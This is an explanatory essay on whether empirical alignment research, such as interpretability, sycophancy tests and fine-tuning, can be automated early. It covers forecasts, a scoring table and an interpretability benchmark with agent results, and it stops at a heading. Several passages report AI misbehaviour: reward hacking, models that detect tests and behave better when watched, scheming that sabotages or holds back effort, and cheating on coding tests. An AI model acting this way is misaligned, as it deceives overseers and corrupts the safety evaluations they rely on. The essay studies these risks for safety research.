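# Is empirical alignment research among the easiest research to automate?

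## The claim and the ordering it challenges

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. "Aligned" describes a system's motives, not its skill or goodness. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives two examples: an aligned system might try to follow its instructions but lack the ability, and a system that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Researchers usually also count methods for overseeing and monitoring a system as alignment research, but not efforts to make the outside world harder for it to harm. The Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in *AI for AI safety*.

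Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and, increasingly, to operate computers. Developers now build them into research agents, which are AI systems that write code, run experiments and decide the next step with little human input. Such agents could do alignment research on other AI systems, some kinds more easily than others. Empirical alignment research uses experiments on models. Conceptual alignment research is about what alignment should mean, which threats matter and what to measure, and experiments can't settle these questions. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes both from the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. The claim that alignment research is easy to automate refers to the empirical kind.

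### What the experiments look like

Empirical alignment researchers probe a model's internals (interpretability), test its behaviour (evaluation) and retrain it (fine-tuning). In each kind of experiment, someone comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs it, analyses the numbers and works out what they mean.

In interpretability, for example, researchers can study a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from its input at every layer. A researcher has the idea that these numbers differ in some regular way between true and false statements. She writes code that feeds the model a few thousand labelled statements, saves the activations from one layer and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict "true" or "false" from them alone. The run is short. In the analysis, she measures the probe's accuracy on subjects absent from its training set and compares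 it with that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. The interpretation is harder, because high accuracy might mean that the activations encode whether a statement is true, or only that the false statements in her set contain odder combinations of words.

Behavioural tests examine a model's outputs rather than its internals. One common target is sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines it as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Suppose the idea is that models cave more often when the user sounds sure. The code makes two versions of each factual question, one plain and one in which the user confidently asserts a wrong answer. It also needs a grader, either a rule that matches answers against a key or a second language model that judges free text. The run collects thousands of replies.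 The analysis gives the share of right answers that turned wrong, with a margin of error, and the researcher reads a sample of the grader's verdicts to see whether she agrees. She then has to decide whether each changed answer was sycophantic or reasonable, since a sensible person might also defer to a user who claimed to be a doctor.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, here to remove the fault that the test exposed. The idea might be to show the model dialogues in which an assistant keeps to a correct answer under pressure, and the coding consists of building those dialogues and the training script. The run can be short. Chen and colleagues allow about 30 minutes on a single data-centre chip for models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. In the analysis, a better sycophancy score alone proves little, so the researcher also checks general knowledge,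 arithmetic and instruction-following to see whether the training damaged anything else. She also uses a held-out test, an evaluation that the researcher or agent does not see until the method is settled. She then has to interpret the result, because the model may have become more truthful, or it may merely have become more stubborn and now ignore users who correct a real mistake.

Every score in these examples is a proxy, a measurable substitute for a property that nobody can measure directly. Proxies leave room for reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the property it stands for. For example, a model that repeats its first answer whatever the user replies would score very well on the sycophancy test.

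### From superalignment to the agents of 2026

OpenAI published the best-known plan for automating this work, *Introducing Superalignment*, in July 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, so it depends on people being able to judge those answers. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, expected that people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than humans. They proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast amounts of computing power to run it, so that it could help work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort, over four years. In episode *24* (2023) of AXRP, an interview podcast about AI safety research, Leike put the deadline at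 mid-2027.

The automated researcher would itself have to be aligned first, and the methods OpenAI listed for that are largely the experiments described above. They included automatically searching for problematic behaviour and problematic internals, and deliberately training misaligned models to confirm that the detection techniques catch them. Leike and Sutskever also called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and recruited machine learning engineers who had never worked on alignment. If they are right about the problem, whatever automates machine learning research should also automate much of alignment research.

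The plan outlasted the team. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, as Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* recounts. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the same idea as central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and to several by individual researchers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) describe a current version of the plan. As they describe it, developers automate experimental work first, by building agents that can do empirical alignment research. They use these agents to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, for each new generation of agents, and automate more of the research as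 they go. Once agents outperform humans at all the relevant alignment tasks, humans hand over primary responsibility for the research. Bowkis and colleagues criticise this plan because they expect such safety cases to mislead.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers (AARs), its name for research agents assigned an alignment problem. In August Chen and colleagues reported on AARs that trained measured faults out of small models. On 6 September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal, which it defined as a system that carries out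 well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI added that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

### Defence first, research later

People hope to use AI for alignment research and for other safety work, such as cybersecurity, biodefence, forecasting and negotiation support, which we can call defensive uses. A common view is that early systems, which are trustworthy but limited, will help with defensive uses, and that only later systems will do alignment research because it requires more capability.

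The reasoning is probably that scanning code for known types of flaw, or watching health data for an outbreak, applies existing methods, whereas research has to find out something nobody knew. A mistake in alignment research may also pass unnoticed into the next system. Writers more often assume this ordering than defend it at length. Carlsmith comes close to stating it in one remark, that "maybe" AI can help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires.

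The order matters because time may be short. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a stage when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, and doubts that anyone can count on it lasting long. If defence can be automated first, humans must do most of the alignment research themselves early in that stage. If alignment experiments can be automated first, people should start handing them over to AI agents now and work on whatever the agents will do badly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the example of stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time however clever the AI is.

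The counterclaim is that this ordering is backwards for at least a large part of alignment research. Much of that research consists of experiments like the three above, which are written in code, run on computers and produce numbers. AI developers have tried hardest to make their models good at this sort of work. Cotton-Barratt calls empirical alignment research the most obvious fit for the capabilities now arriving. Cotra expects AI to help less the further a task is from machine learning research and software engineering. She places a big chunk of safety research close to both, and moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design far away. Her evidence is informal and comes from her friends, among whom those who get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. Speeding up a person's work is also much less than replacing the person. Cybersecurity is close to software engineering too, so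 her argument reverses the order for some defensive uses and leaves it open for others.

None of this makes conceptual research easy, and proponents of the counterclaim don't think it does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be harder to automate because people have little except further thought to check it with. He hopes that automated experimenters can do a huge amount of work on methods for supervising AI, and that these methods will then help automate the rest.

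### What "easy to automate" could mean

The phrase runs together three questions, and the evidence on them differs a lot.

According to Transformer, leading models can already write the code for an experiment that someone else has specified, run it and plot the results, with some human supervision. In the sycophancy example, the agent would receive the question pairs and the grading rule, and return the share of answers that changed. OpenAI's definition of a research intern describes much the same ability, applied to work that lasts several days.

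To run a whole project on a given measure, an agent would receive the sycophancy score and an instruction to improve it, and would have to think of training methods, try them, read the results and try again. This works best where the task is outcome-gradable, meaning that a score can measure success without expert judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) counts resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and small retraining challenges among such tasks. Anthropic's agents also worked on an outcome-gradable task, but the company explained in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it had deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

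It is unclear whether agents can choose what is worth measuring. For example, someone had to decide that sycophancy deserved attention and that the share of changed answers was a fair way to measure it. Decisions like these are often hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning that they lack clear success criteria and human judges make systematic errors on them. frmsaul leaves them to human researchers for now, as does OpenAI, where people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

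Cotton-Barratt classes the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work rather than empirical research, while granting that the two are tightly intertwined in current practice and that the design is often the hardest part. If metric design is excluded, the claim that empirical alignment research is easy to automate nearly follows from general progress in coding agents. Including it extends the claim to work on which agents have shown much less ability. Two people could therefore agree about everything agents can do and still disagree about the claim, because only one of them counts metric design as empirical research.

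"Among the easiest" also needs a comparison class, and three are useful. The nearest is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer. It requires very nearly the same skills, as Cotton-Barratt notes, but its results are often easier to score. In Carlsmith's terms, capabilities research has many "number-go-up" tasks, which are judged mainly by whether a clear metric improved. Empirical alignment research looks more like normal science, where a judge must also decide whether a result is interesting and whether the hypothesis fits the data.

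Other sciences make up another class. Carlsmith groups biology, physics and neuroscience with empirical alignment research when it comes to judging results. Alignment has a practical advantage over much of that group because its experiments run entirely on computers and don't require waiting for cells to grow. Some of the evidence comes from AI-scientist pipelines, which are systems of agents that cover the research cycle from idea to written paper.

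The last class is defensive uses, and only a comparison with these tests the assumed ordering, in which defensive uses come first. Agents might take over alignment experiments later than capabilities research but well before they are much use in a negotiation or a biodefence programme, which would contradict that ordering. Alignment could also turn out easier to automate than every laboratory science but harder than cybersecurity, in which case the ordering would hold at least for cybersecurity.

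## Reasons to expect alignment experiments to be easy or hard to automate

Whether AI can automate alignment experiments depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. If developers can score a piece of research, they can train a model directly on the score. They can also skip the training, change an agent's tools or instructions, and see whether its work improves. Where developers can't judge the work, Carlsmith expects several problems. For example, the agent may cheat to get a good evaluation, or people may not know how to interpret its output.

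### Three grades of feedback

Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people evaluate it. His standard measure for number-go-up research is a language model's error in predicting internet text, which a computer can calculate in moments. In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, but they can settle many of them by running another experiment or checking the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people can do neither, so they form views by thinking and arguing, and don't find out afterwards who was right.

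The grades describe how research can be checked, not what kind of thinking it requires. Relativity took a huge conceptual leap, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it using predictions and mathematics.

Alignment experiments are mostly normal science, but some fall into a category that is easier to automate because they aim to lower a measurable number, such as the rate of sycophancy or reward hacking. Carlsmith is hopeful about this work mainly because scientists have made a lot of clear progress that experts agree on, while philosophers still disagree. Scientists have a weaker record in fields where experiments are difficult. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Alignment researchers have an advantage over both, because they can record every number inside a model and rerun it as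 often as they like.

He also expects commercial incentives to help. Companies want AI that can cure diseases and improve other AI, and both require ways to judge work that has no simple score. Alignment researchers could use the same methods. But companies may automate capabilities research long before biology, and then these methods could come too late. Alignment is also a young field, with few good examples to train AI on and few experts to give feedback.

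One commenter on the essay objected that normal science needs more conceptual thinking than this scheme suggests. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both figures, because one of them apparently measured how fast the chemical clears the gap between cells instead. The truth probe described earlier could fail in the same way, since its accuracy would replicate even if it had only learned to spot odd wording.

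Carlsmith points out that a proposed interpretation usually makes its own predictions, which people can test, but someone has to propose the interpretation first. If an agent reports a flaw in a study, people can check the flaw, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they can't easily check that. This seems to be a real obstacle to automating alignment experiments, but it is equally an obstacle to automating biology, so it doesn't make alignment harder to automate than other sciences.

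### Fixed procedures and open-ended research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides the problem differently in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). In "pipeline automation", AI carries out a procedure that people designed, with small changes for each case. In "research automation", AI takes over more and more of the research itself, including coming up with ideas. In April 2025 Hobbhahn thought developers could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research.

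Hobbhahn's plan would automate the building of evaluations in stages. Models already write simple question-and-answer tests. Next, they would generate whole simulated environments. Agents would then build and improve these environments around the clock while people decide which threats to test for. In the last stage, agents would choose the threats too. Hobbhahn thinks building evaluations is a much narrower skill than AI research in general, and that specialised agents might master it at least one model generation earlier.

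Interpretability has similar routine tasks. Researchers pick out features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations, and label each one by the inputs that trigger it. They then combine features into circuits and check how often the labels are wrong. Hobbhahn notes that much of this work becomes repetitive once someone has solved the hard conceptual question behind it.

Open-ended research isn't always harder to automate. An agent could improve a monitor (a model that watches another model for bad behaviour) by varying the prompt, training recipe or data mix, or by combining several monitors. Hobbhahn expects better execution to bring a lot of progress there, with almost no new insight. He is less optimistic about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check, and about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately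 give a fault in order to study it. He thinks progress in both areas depends mostly on new ideas, and he expects many projects in them to be harder to automate than the median capabilities project. All of this is empirical alignment research, so any single answer about how easy the field is to automate will be wrong for some of it.

Hobbhahn also expected research automation to advance in stages. Agents would first manage well-scoped projects of 30 minutes, then of four hours, then poorly scoped projects of eight hours or more, and finally projects lasting months. He expected task length and independence to grow together, but task length has since grown faster. OpenAI's research intern handles some tasks that would take a researcher a few days, but only well-defined ones. In spring 2026, David Africa expected a similar gap to last a while. In his moderate scenario, agents can work alone for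 about a week by mid-2027, enough to take over open-ended experimental work in machine learning but not a full research cycle.

### When someone else supplies the metric

Cotton-Barratt uses "empirical research" only for experiments whose aim is already settled. For example, an agent might find out how two quantities are related or, before long, which training methods raise scores on a given alignment benchmark. He calls the engineering of particular systems "direct alignment work", which can include having AI supervise a system while it trains.

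His case for the experiments rests on the skills they share with capabilities research, which companies are automating anyway. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* likewise says that many alignment tasks plausibly consist of writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power and finding good training data. In the research organisation Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), some participants' accounts of their work suggested that agents able to implement and debug experiments might automate half of their working hours. If alignment researchers spend their time similarly, the same agents would save them about as much of it.

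Cotton-Barratt concludes from the overlap that nobody needs to make a special effort to automate alignment experiments. He would rather people worked on what the automated experiments will need, above all better measures of alignment. But he doesn't count designing those measures as empirical research, which might seem to make his claim true by definition.

Part of empirical alignment research is among the easiest research to automate. One of the main reasons alignment experiments are harder to automate than capabilities experiments is that they lack good metrics. Once someone supplies a metric, an agent goes through the same cycle of code, training runs and results in both fields, so alignment experiments become, almost by definition, about as easy to automate as capabilities experiments. Either could still be hard to automate. Researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage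 of training a language model, have always had an excellent metric in prediction error, but their experiments still need enormous amounts of computing power, and more AI workers don't remove that constraint.

How long a metric stays useful also affects how easy an experiment is to automate. On the sycophancy test, someone chooses the measure once and an agent can then work on it for days. With the truth probe, the researcher has to ask what the probe has learned after any surprising result, and then invent a new control. Experiments like this need new metrics throughout, so an agent that can't design them will keep stopping to ask for help. Cotton-Barratt's boundary therefore probably fits a future division of labour better than it fits what alignment researchers do now.

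Hobbhahn expects AI to build evaluations early, whereas Cotton-Barratt leaves their design to conceptual researchers. They seem to disagree, but their views are compatible if writing ten thousand scenarios about a known danger is routine and identifying the danger is not.

Even with a metric to optimise, alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research. Simon Lermen of MATS Research argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) that a model can't fake a high level of ability but can fake good behaviour if it recognises a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best public models went from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026, and the gain reflects increased ability. Safety scores are harder to interpret. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos, in which the model mentioned being tested in about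 1% of transcripts, while probes of its activations found signs that it was aware of being tested in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with this awareness, misaligned behaviour rose modestly.

Capabilities researchers also have problems with their metrics, since models, as Carlsmith observes, already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on. But if a company's training teaches a model to game coding tests, customers will soon complain, whereas a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may give nobody a reason to complain. Lermen's argument therefore weakens the claim that alignment and capabilities research are equally easy to automate, even when metrics are supplied. The argument is strongest for tests of deception or power-seeking, and weakest for interpretability methods and for simple faults that a model has no reason to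 hide.

### A forecast from seven factors

Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) is the most detailed attempt to combine these considerations. Wehner asked in what order AI will speed up progress tenfold in each of ten areas of AI research. A speed-up of this size doesn't require full automation, and he thinks his conclusions would be much the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold.

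Five of his areas are safety research, including dangerous-capability tests and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned. The other five are capabilities research, such as post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

Wehner scored every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI can speed up the area more easily, and took a weighted average. The heaviest weights, 2.5 each, go to the quality of feedback and to whether a field is short of labour rather than computing power. The labour factor matters because extra AI workers help less in a field that is short of chips. The balance of engineering over insight has a weight of 1.5, and short tasks a weight of 1.0. The remaining factors are companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), the risk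 of scheming, in which misaligned AI deliberately sabotages the work or holds back its best efforts (0.4), and the supply of papers and code to learn from (0.2).

| Area | Short tasks | Engineering | Data | Feedback | Labour, not compute | Low scheming risk | Incentive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Interpretability | 7.62 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 5.53 |
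| Alignment theory | 2.12 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.76 |
| AI control | 6.25 | 6.06 | 2.00 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 1.00 | 4.62 | 5.78 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 7.62 | 7.56 | 4.12 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 5.38 | 5.93 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 3.12 | 6.12 | 7.75 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 9.00 | 9.38 | 5.37 |
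| Post-training | 5.00 | 6.75 | 7.00 | 7.38 | 4.38 | 7.00 | 9.38 | 6.21 |
| Data generation | 6.12 | 8.86 | 6.38 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 6.22 |
| Agent scaffolding | 7.50 | 7.50 | 5.88 | 7.50 | 6.62 | 9.00 | 8.75 | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | 6.12 | 6.23 | 7.00 | 9.12 | 5.25 | 9.00 | 9.12 | 7.09 |

Wehner's average score is 5.21 for safety research and 6.45 for capabilities research, so he expects most capabilities areas to speed up first. Pre-training is the exception because it needs so much computing power. His safety average includes alignment theory, which is conceptual. The other four safety areas average 5.50, still about a point below capabilities research.

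The scores are informed guesses. For each area, Wehner skimmed some papers and read AI-written reports on researchers' daily work before rating it. He also counted papers on Google Scholar to judge the supply of data, and had a small language model rate ten papers per area for insight. He then averaged his ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own a weight of five-eighths. He spent about a week on the project and says he is quite unsure of both the scores and the weights. The scores have two decimal places because they are averages, not because they are precise.

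### What the ranking depends on

The table still shows which assumptions matter. Capabilities research leads by 1.24 points on average. Better feedback adds 1.18 points to that lead, and engineering, scheming risk, incentives and data together add about another 1.1. Safety experiments need less computing power, which reduces the lead by 1.05. Task length makes almost no difference.

If interpretability researchers had feedback as good as Wehner assumes for post-training, their feedback score would be 7.38 instead of 3.88. Multiplying the difference of 3.5 by the weight of 2.5 and dividing by 8.6 adds 1.02 to interpretability's overall score, raising it from 5.53 to about 6.55. The same feedback score would raise dangerous-capability evaluations from 5.93 to about 7.02. Both would then score higher than post-training, which scores 6.21. The ranking therefore depends heavily on feedback, and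 if all five safety areas had feedback as good as the capabilities average, the two groups would score almost the same, at 6.39 and 6.45.

People disagree about how good the feedback is. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), a self-described rough ranking by someone entering the field, gives interpretability five out of five for feedback and evaluations only two. If Wehner had also given interpretability full marks for feedback, its score would be 7.31, second only to scaffolding. The high rating rests on methods such as steering, in which researchers alter a model's activations and can easily check whether its output changes as intended. It is much harder to verify that an explanation of the model's inner workings is correct, and Wehner's lower score seems more accurate for that part of the field.

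Researchers can also improve the feedback by turning more safety problems into number-go-up research, as Wehner recommends. For example, *Takes on automating alignment* (2026) suggests studying which training data make a model misaligned by scoring each filtering method on how much misalignment it removes per data point discarded, and letting an agent try to raise that score. The post warns that carelessly designed tasks of this kind encourage reward hacking, and suggests using a held-out test and planting traps that reveal cheating.

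Cotton-Barratt counts inventing such a score as conceptual work. The recalculation therefore gives a rough estimate of what he leaves out, about one point on Wehner's scale, which is enough to determine whether interpretability comes before or after post-training. Anthropic chose measured faults such as sycophancy for its AARs partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works without relying on a fallible person's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues expect misleading safety cases in the large part of alignment research that has no such benchmark.

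Computing power matters nearly as much as feedback in the table. If safety experiments needed as much of it as capabilities experiments, the gap between the averages would grow from 1.24 to 2.29. Safety research's advantage here looks real for now. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who follows both kinds of automated research, argues that cheap experiments let agents make many more attempts for the same budget. Cirstea also says published results are stronger for automated safety research than for automated capabilities research, and cites agents that discovered better algorithms for attacking language models.

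Published results may be a skewed sample, since companies have good commercial reasons to keep capabilities work to themselves. Cirstea also quotes a speaker who said that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained another on its own. The advantage in computing power could also shrink. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary pre-training produced scheming models, alignment researchers might have to experiment with pre-training itself, and their costs would rise fast.

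Task length is a minor factor in the table, but one commenter on the forecast thought it would hold back capabilities research much more than alignment research. If an AI can do most tasks that take a week, developers who want to know whether a new version is better have to give it even longer tasks and wait, or find a quick substitute. Pre-training research already has a quick substitute in prediction error, and efficiency research avoids the problem because it aims to make the same model cheaper. Other areas of capabilities research don't avoid it. Alignment researchers already rely on shorter tests because they could never run the natural long one, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see what it does.

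The commenter later decided that this was a point about feedback. If post-training had the feedback score Wehner gives interpretability, its overall score would drop to 5.19, below interpretability's 5.53. With the same change, scaffolding would drop only to 6.30 and stay ahead of every safety area. The argument might reorder the middle of the table, but it wouldn't by itself put safety research first. Alignment's short tests are also quick partly because they leave out the situation people most worry about.

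Another reader suggested that Wehner had assumed capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. All five of his capabilities areas involve refining the current kind of language model, and none covers the sort of work that produced the transformer, the design these models use. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if progress came from a different kind of system.

All these comparisons assume that the areas will speed up at noticeably different times. A commenter on *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* doubted this, arguing that models already have the technical knowledge for each subfield but lack a general ability to explore questions that nobody has specified narrowly. Once they acquire it, all the subfields would be automated at about the same time. The ranking's author replied that models will learn some research skills, such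 as implementation and review, before others, so fields that rely on those skills should be automated first, though the rest wouldn't be far behind. Wehner also lists near-simultaneous speed-ups among the weaknesses of his method. If they happen, alignment experiments will be no easier or harder to automate than most other AI research, and any head start will be limited to work that people have already turned into well-specified tasks.

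## Tests of agents on interpretability and behavioural audits

Researchers who study models' internals or test their behaviour have turned some of their routine work into well-specified tasks, so agents can be scored on at least parts of real alignment work.

### From labelling neurons to designing experiments

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another. A neuron is a single unit of a network that responds strongly to some pieces of text and weakly to others. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text together with the responses of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's responses to a test passage. An explanation scored higher when these predictions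 were closer to the neuron's actual responses.

People designed that experiment, and the models only carried it out. MAIA, an agent that Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built in 2024 to study vision models, made and edited its own test images and revised its hypotheses as results came in. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues credit this work with showing that agents can design interpretability experiments themselves.

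In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents", partly because researchers can test a finding by intervening in the model. He also thinks the bottleneck moved during 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they report.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *f* of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an agent for explaining such features, gives the quantity that training tries to minimise:

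loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activations x̂ are from the originals. The other term adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this term. Ideally, each remaining feature represents something a person would recognise, such as cats or Portuguese text. The autoencoder doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

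In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find the feature that best represents a given concept. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent gets a description of the concept and access to a dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, and must submit one feature. The tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, tax filing, job adverts and cats.

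The agent writes short texts, up to 64 at a time, and a tool returns either the features that respond most strongly to them or the responses of particular features the agent wants to check. The agent can make any number of requests within an hour. A careful agent looking for a feature that responds to Portuguese would write some Portuguese sentences, the same sentences in Spanish, and an English paragraph about Portugal.

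The evaluator then compares the submitted feature with an "expert" one, using texts that the agent never saw. For cats, the expert feature comes from a public library of features, and for the other concepts Tan and colleagues chose it by a standard selection procedure. The rank score measures how prominent the submitted feature is. On each text about the concept, the evaluator ranks the whole dictionary by strength of response. If *r* is a feature's average rank, then

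Rank = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(submitted) + r(expert))

If the expert's feature has an average rank of 10 and the submitted feature has a rank of 30, the score is 100 × 20/40, or 50. Equal ranks score 100, and a submitted feature more prominent than the expert's scores above 100.

Selectivity is about telling the concept apart from lookalikes. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text about the concept triggers the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen control text, with ties counting half:

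Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

A feature that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5 and scores 0, while one that gets 95% of these comparisons right scores 90.

For the steering score, the evaluator adds the feature's direction to Gemma's activations while Gemma answers 20 ordinary requests, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old. If a Portuguese feature works, the explanation comes out in Portuguese. GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in each answer, from 0 to 4. It also rates answers without steering and answers steered in a random direction. If *T* is the average rating, then

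Steering = 100 × max(0, (T(feature) − max(T(unsteered), T(random))) / 4)

The overall score is the plain average of the three. Every agent attempted every task three times.

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert features* | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
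| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agents scored 92.91 on selectivity, close to the expert features' 98.92. On steering, the best agent score was 31.47, against 57.75 for the expert features. So agents can find a feature that reliably accompanies a concept, but the features they pick are much less likely than the expert ones to change what the model does.

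The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts to choose the expert features, which gave those features an advantage on rank and selectivity. The agents' tool also reported only activations, so they couldn't test steering before submitting. No person did the tasks under the same conditions, so 85.56 isn't a human score.

Agents can find features that score higher on steering than the expert features. On real-estate listings, the expert feature scored about 39, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. However, steering with those two made a third to a half of Gemma's answers break down into repetition or nonsense. Such high scores were also unusual. Tan and colleagues looked at 13 tasks on which every agent had at some point passed over the expert feature. The features they chose instead scored between about 10 and 20 on steering,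 depending on the agent, and roughly a quarter of the resulting answers broke down.

### What the agents misread

Many of the experiments were well designed. While looking for a feature that detects cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that scored 32.92 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and submitted the expert feature instead.

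The same model did much worse on Portuguese. In one run it devised a sensible test, a passage about going to a bakery written in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted had responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81), and its steering score was zero. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It tested its feature on a patient history that contained no symptoms, got a strong response of 70.25, and called this negligible in its report. In both cases the agent submitted a feature despite evidence against it from the agent's own test.

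Agents also differed in how much they checked. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 submitted the expert feature about equally often, in 25 and 24 of 60 runs. But in 21 runs Sonnet saw the feature in its search results and never tested it, compared with five runs for Opus. More searching didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 had the top overall score and wrote an average of 39 texts per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 115 and came seventh.

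Sol's low score is partly due to how the benchmark defines success, which the agents did not choose. In one run on Portuguese, Sol's feature separated Portuguese from everything else perfectly and steered Gemma slightly better than the expert's feature did, scoring 88.75 against 85. But it was less prominent, with an average rank of 643 against 13 for the expert's, so its rank score was 3.97 and its overall score was 64. A researcher who wanted to steer the model would probably prefer Sol's feature.

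Tan and colleagues also compared overall scores with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found a rank correlation of 0.800. This is weak evidence that agents will get better at interpretability simply because models improve in general, since the comparison covers just four models. The two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring models, and a random ordering would agree at least that closely one time in six. For steering, the correlation was only 0.400, so there is even less reason to expect general progress to close the largest gap.

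### Explaining features and circuits

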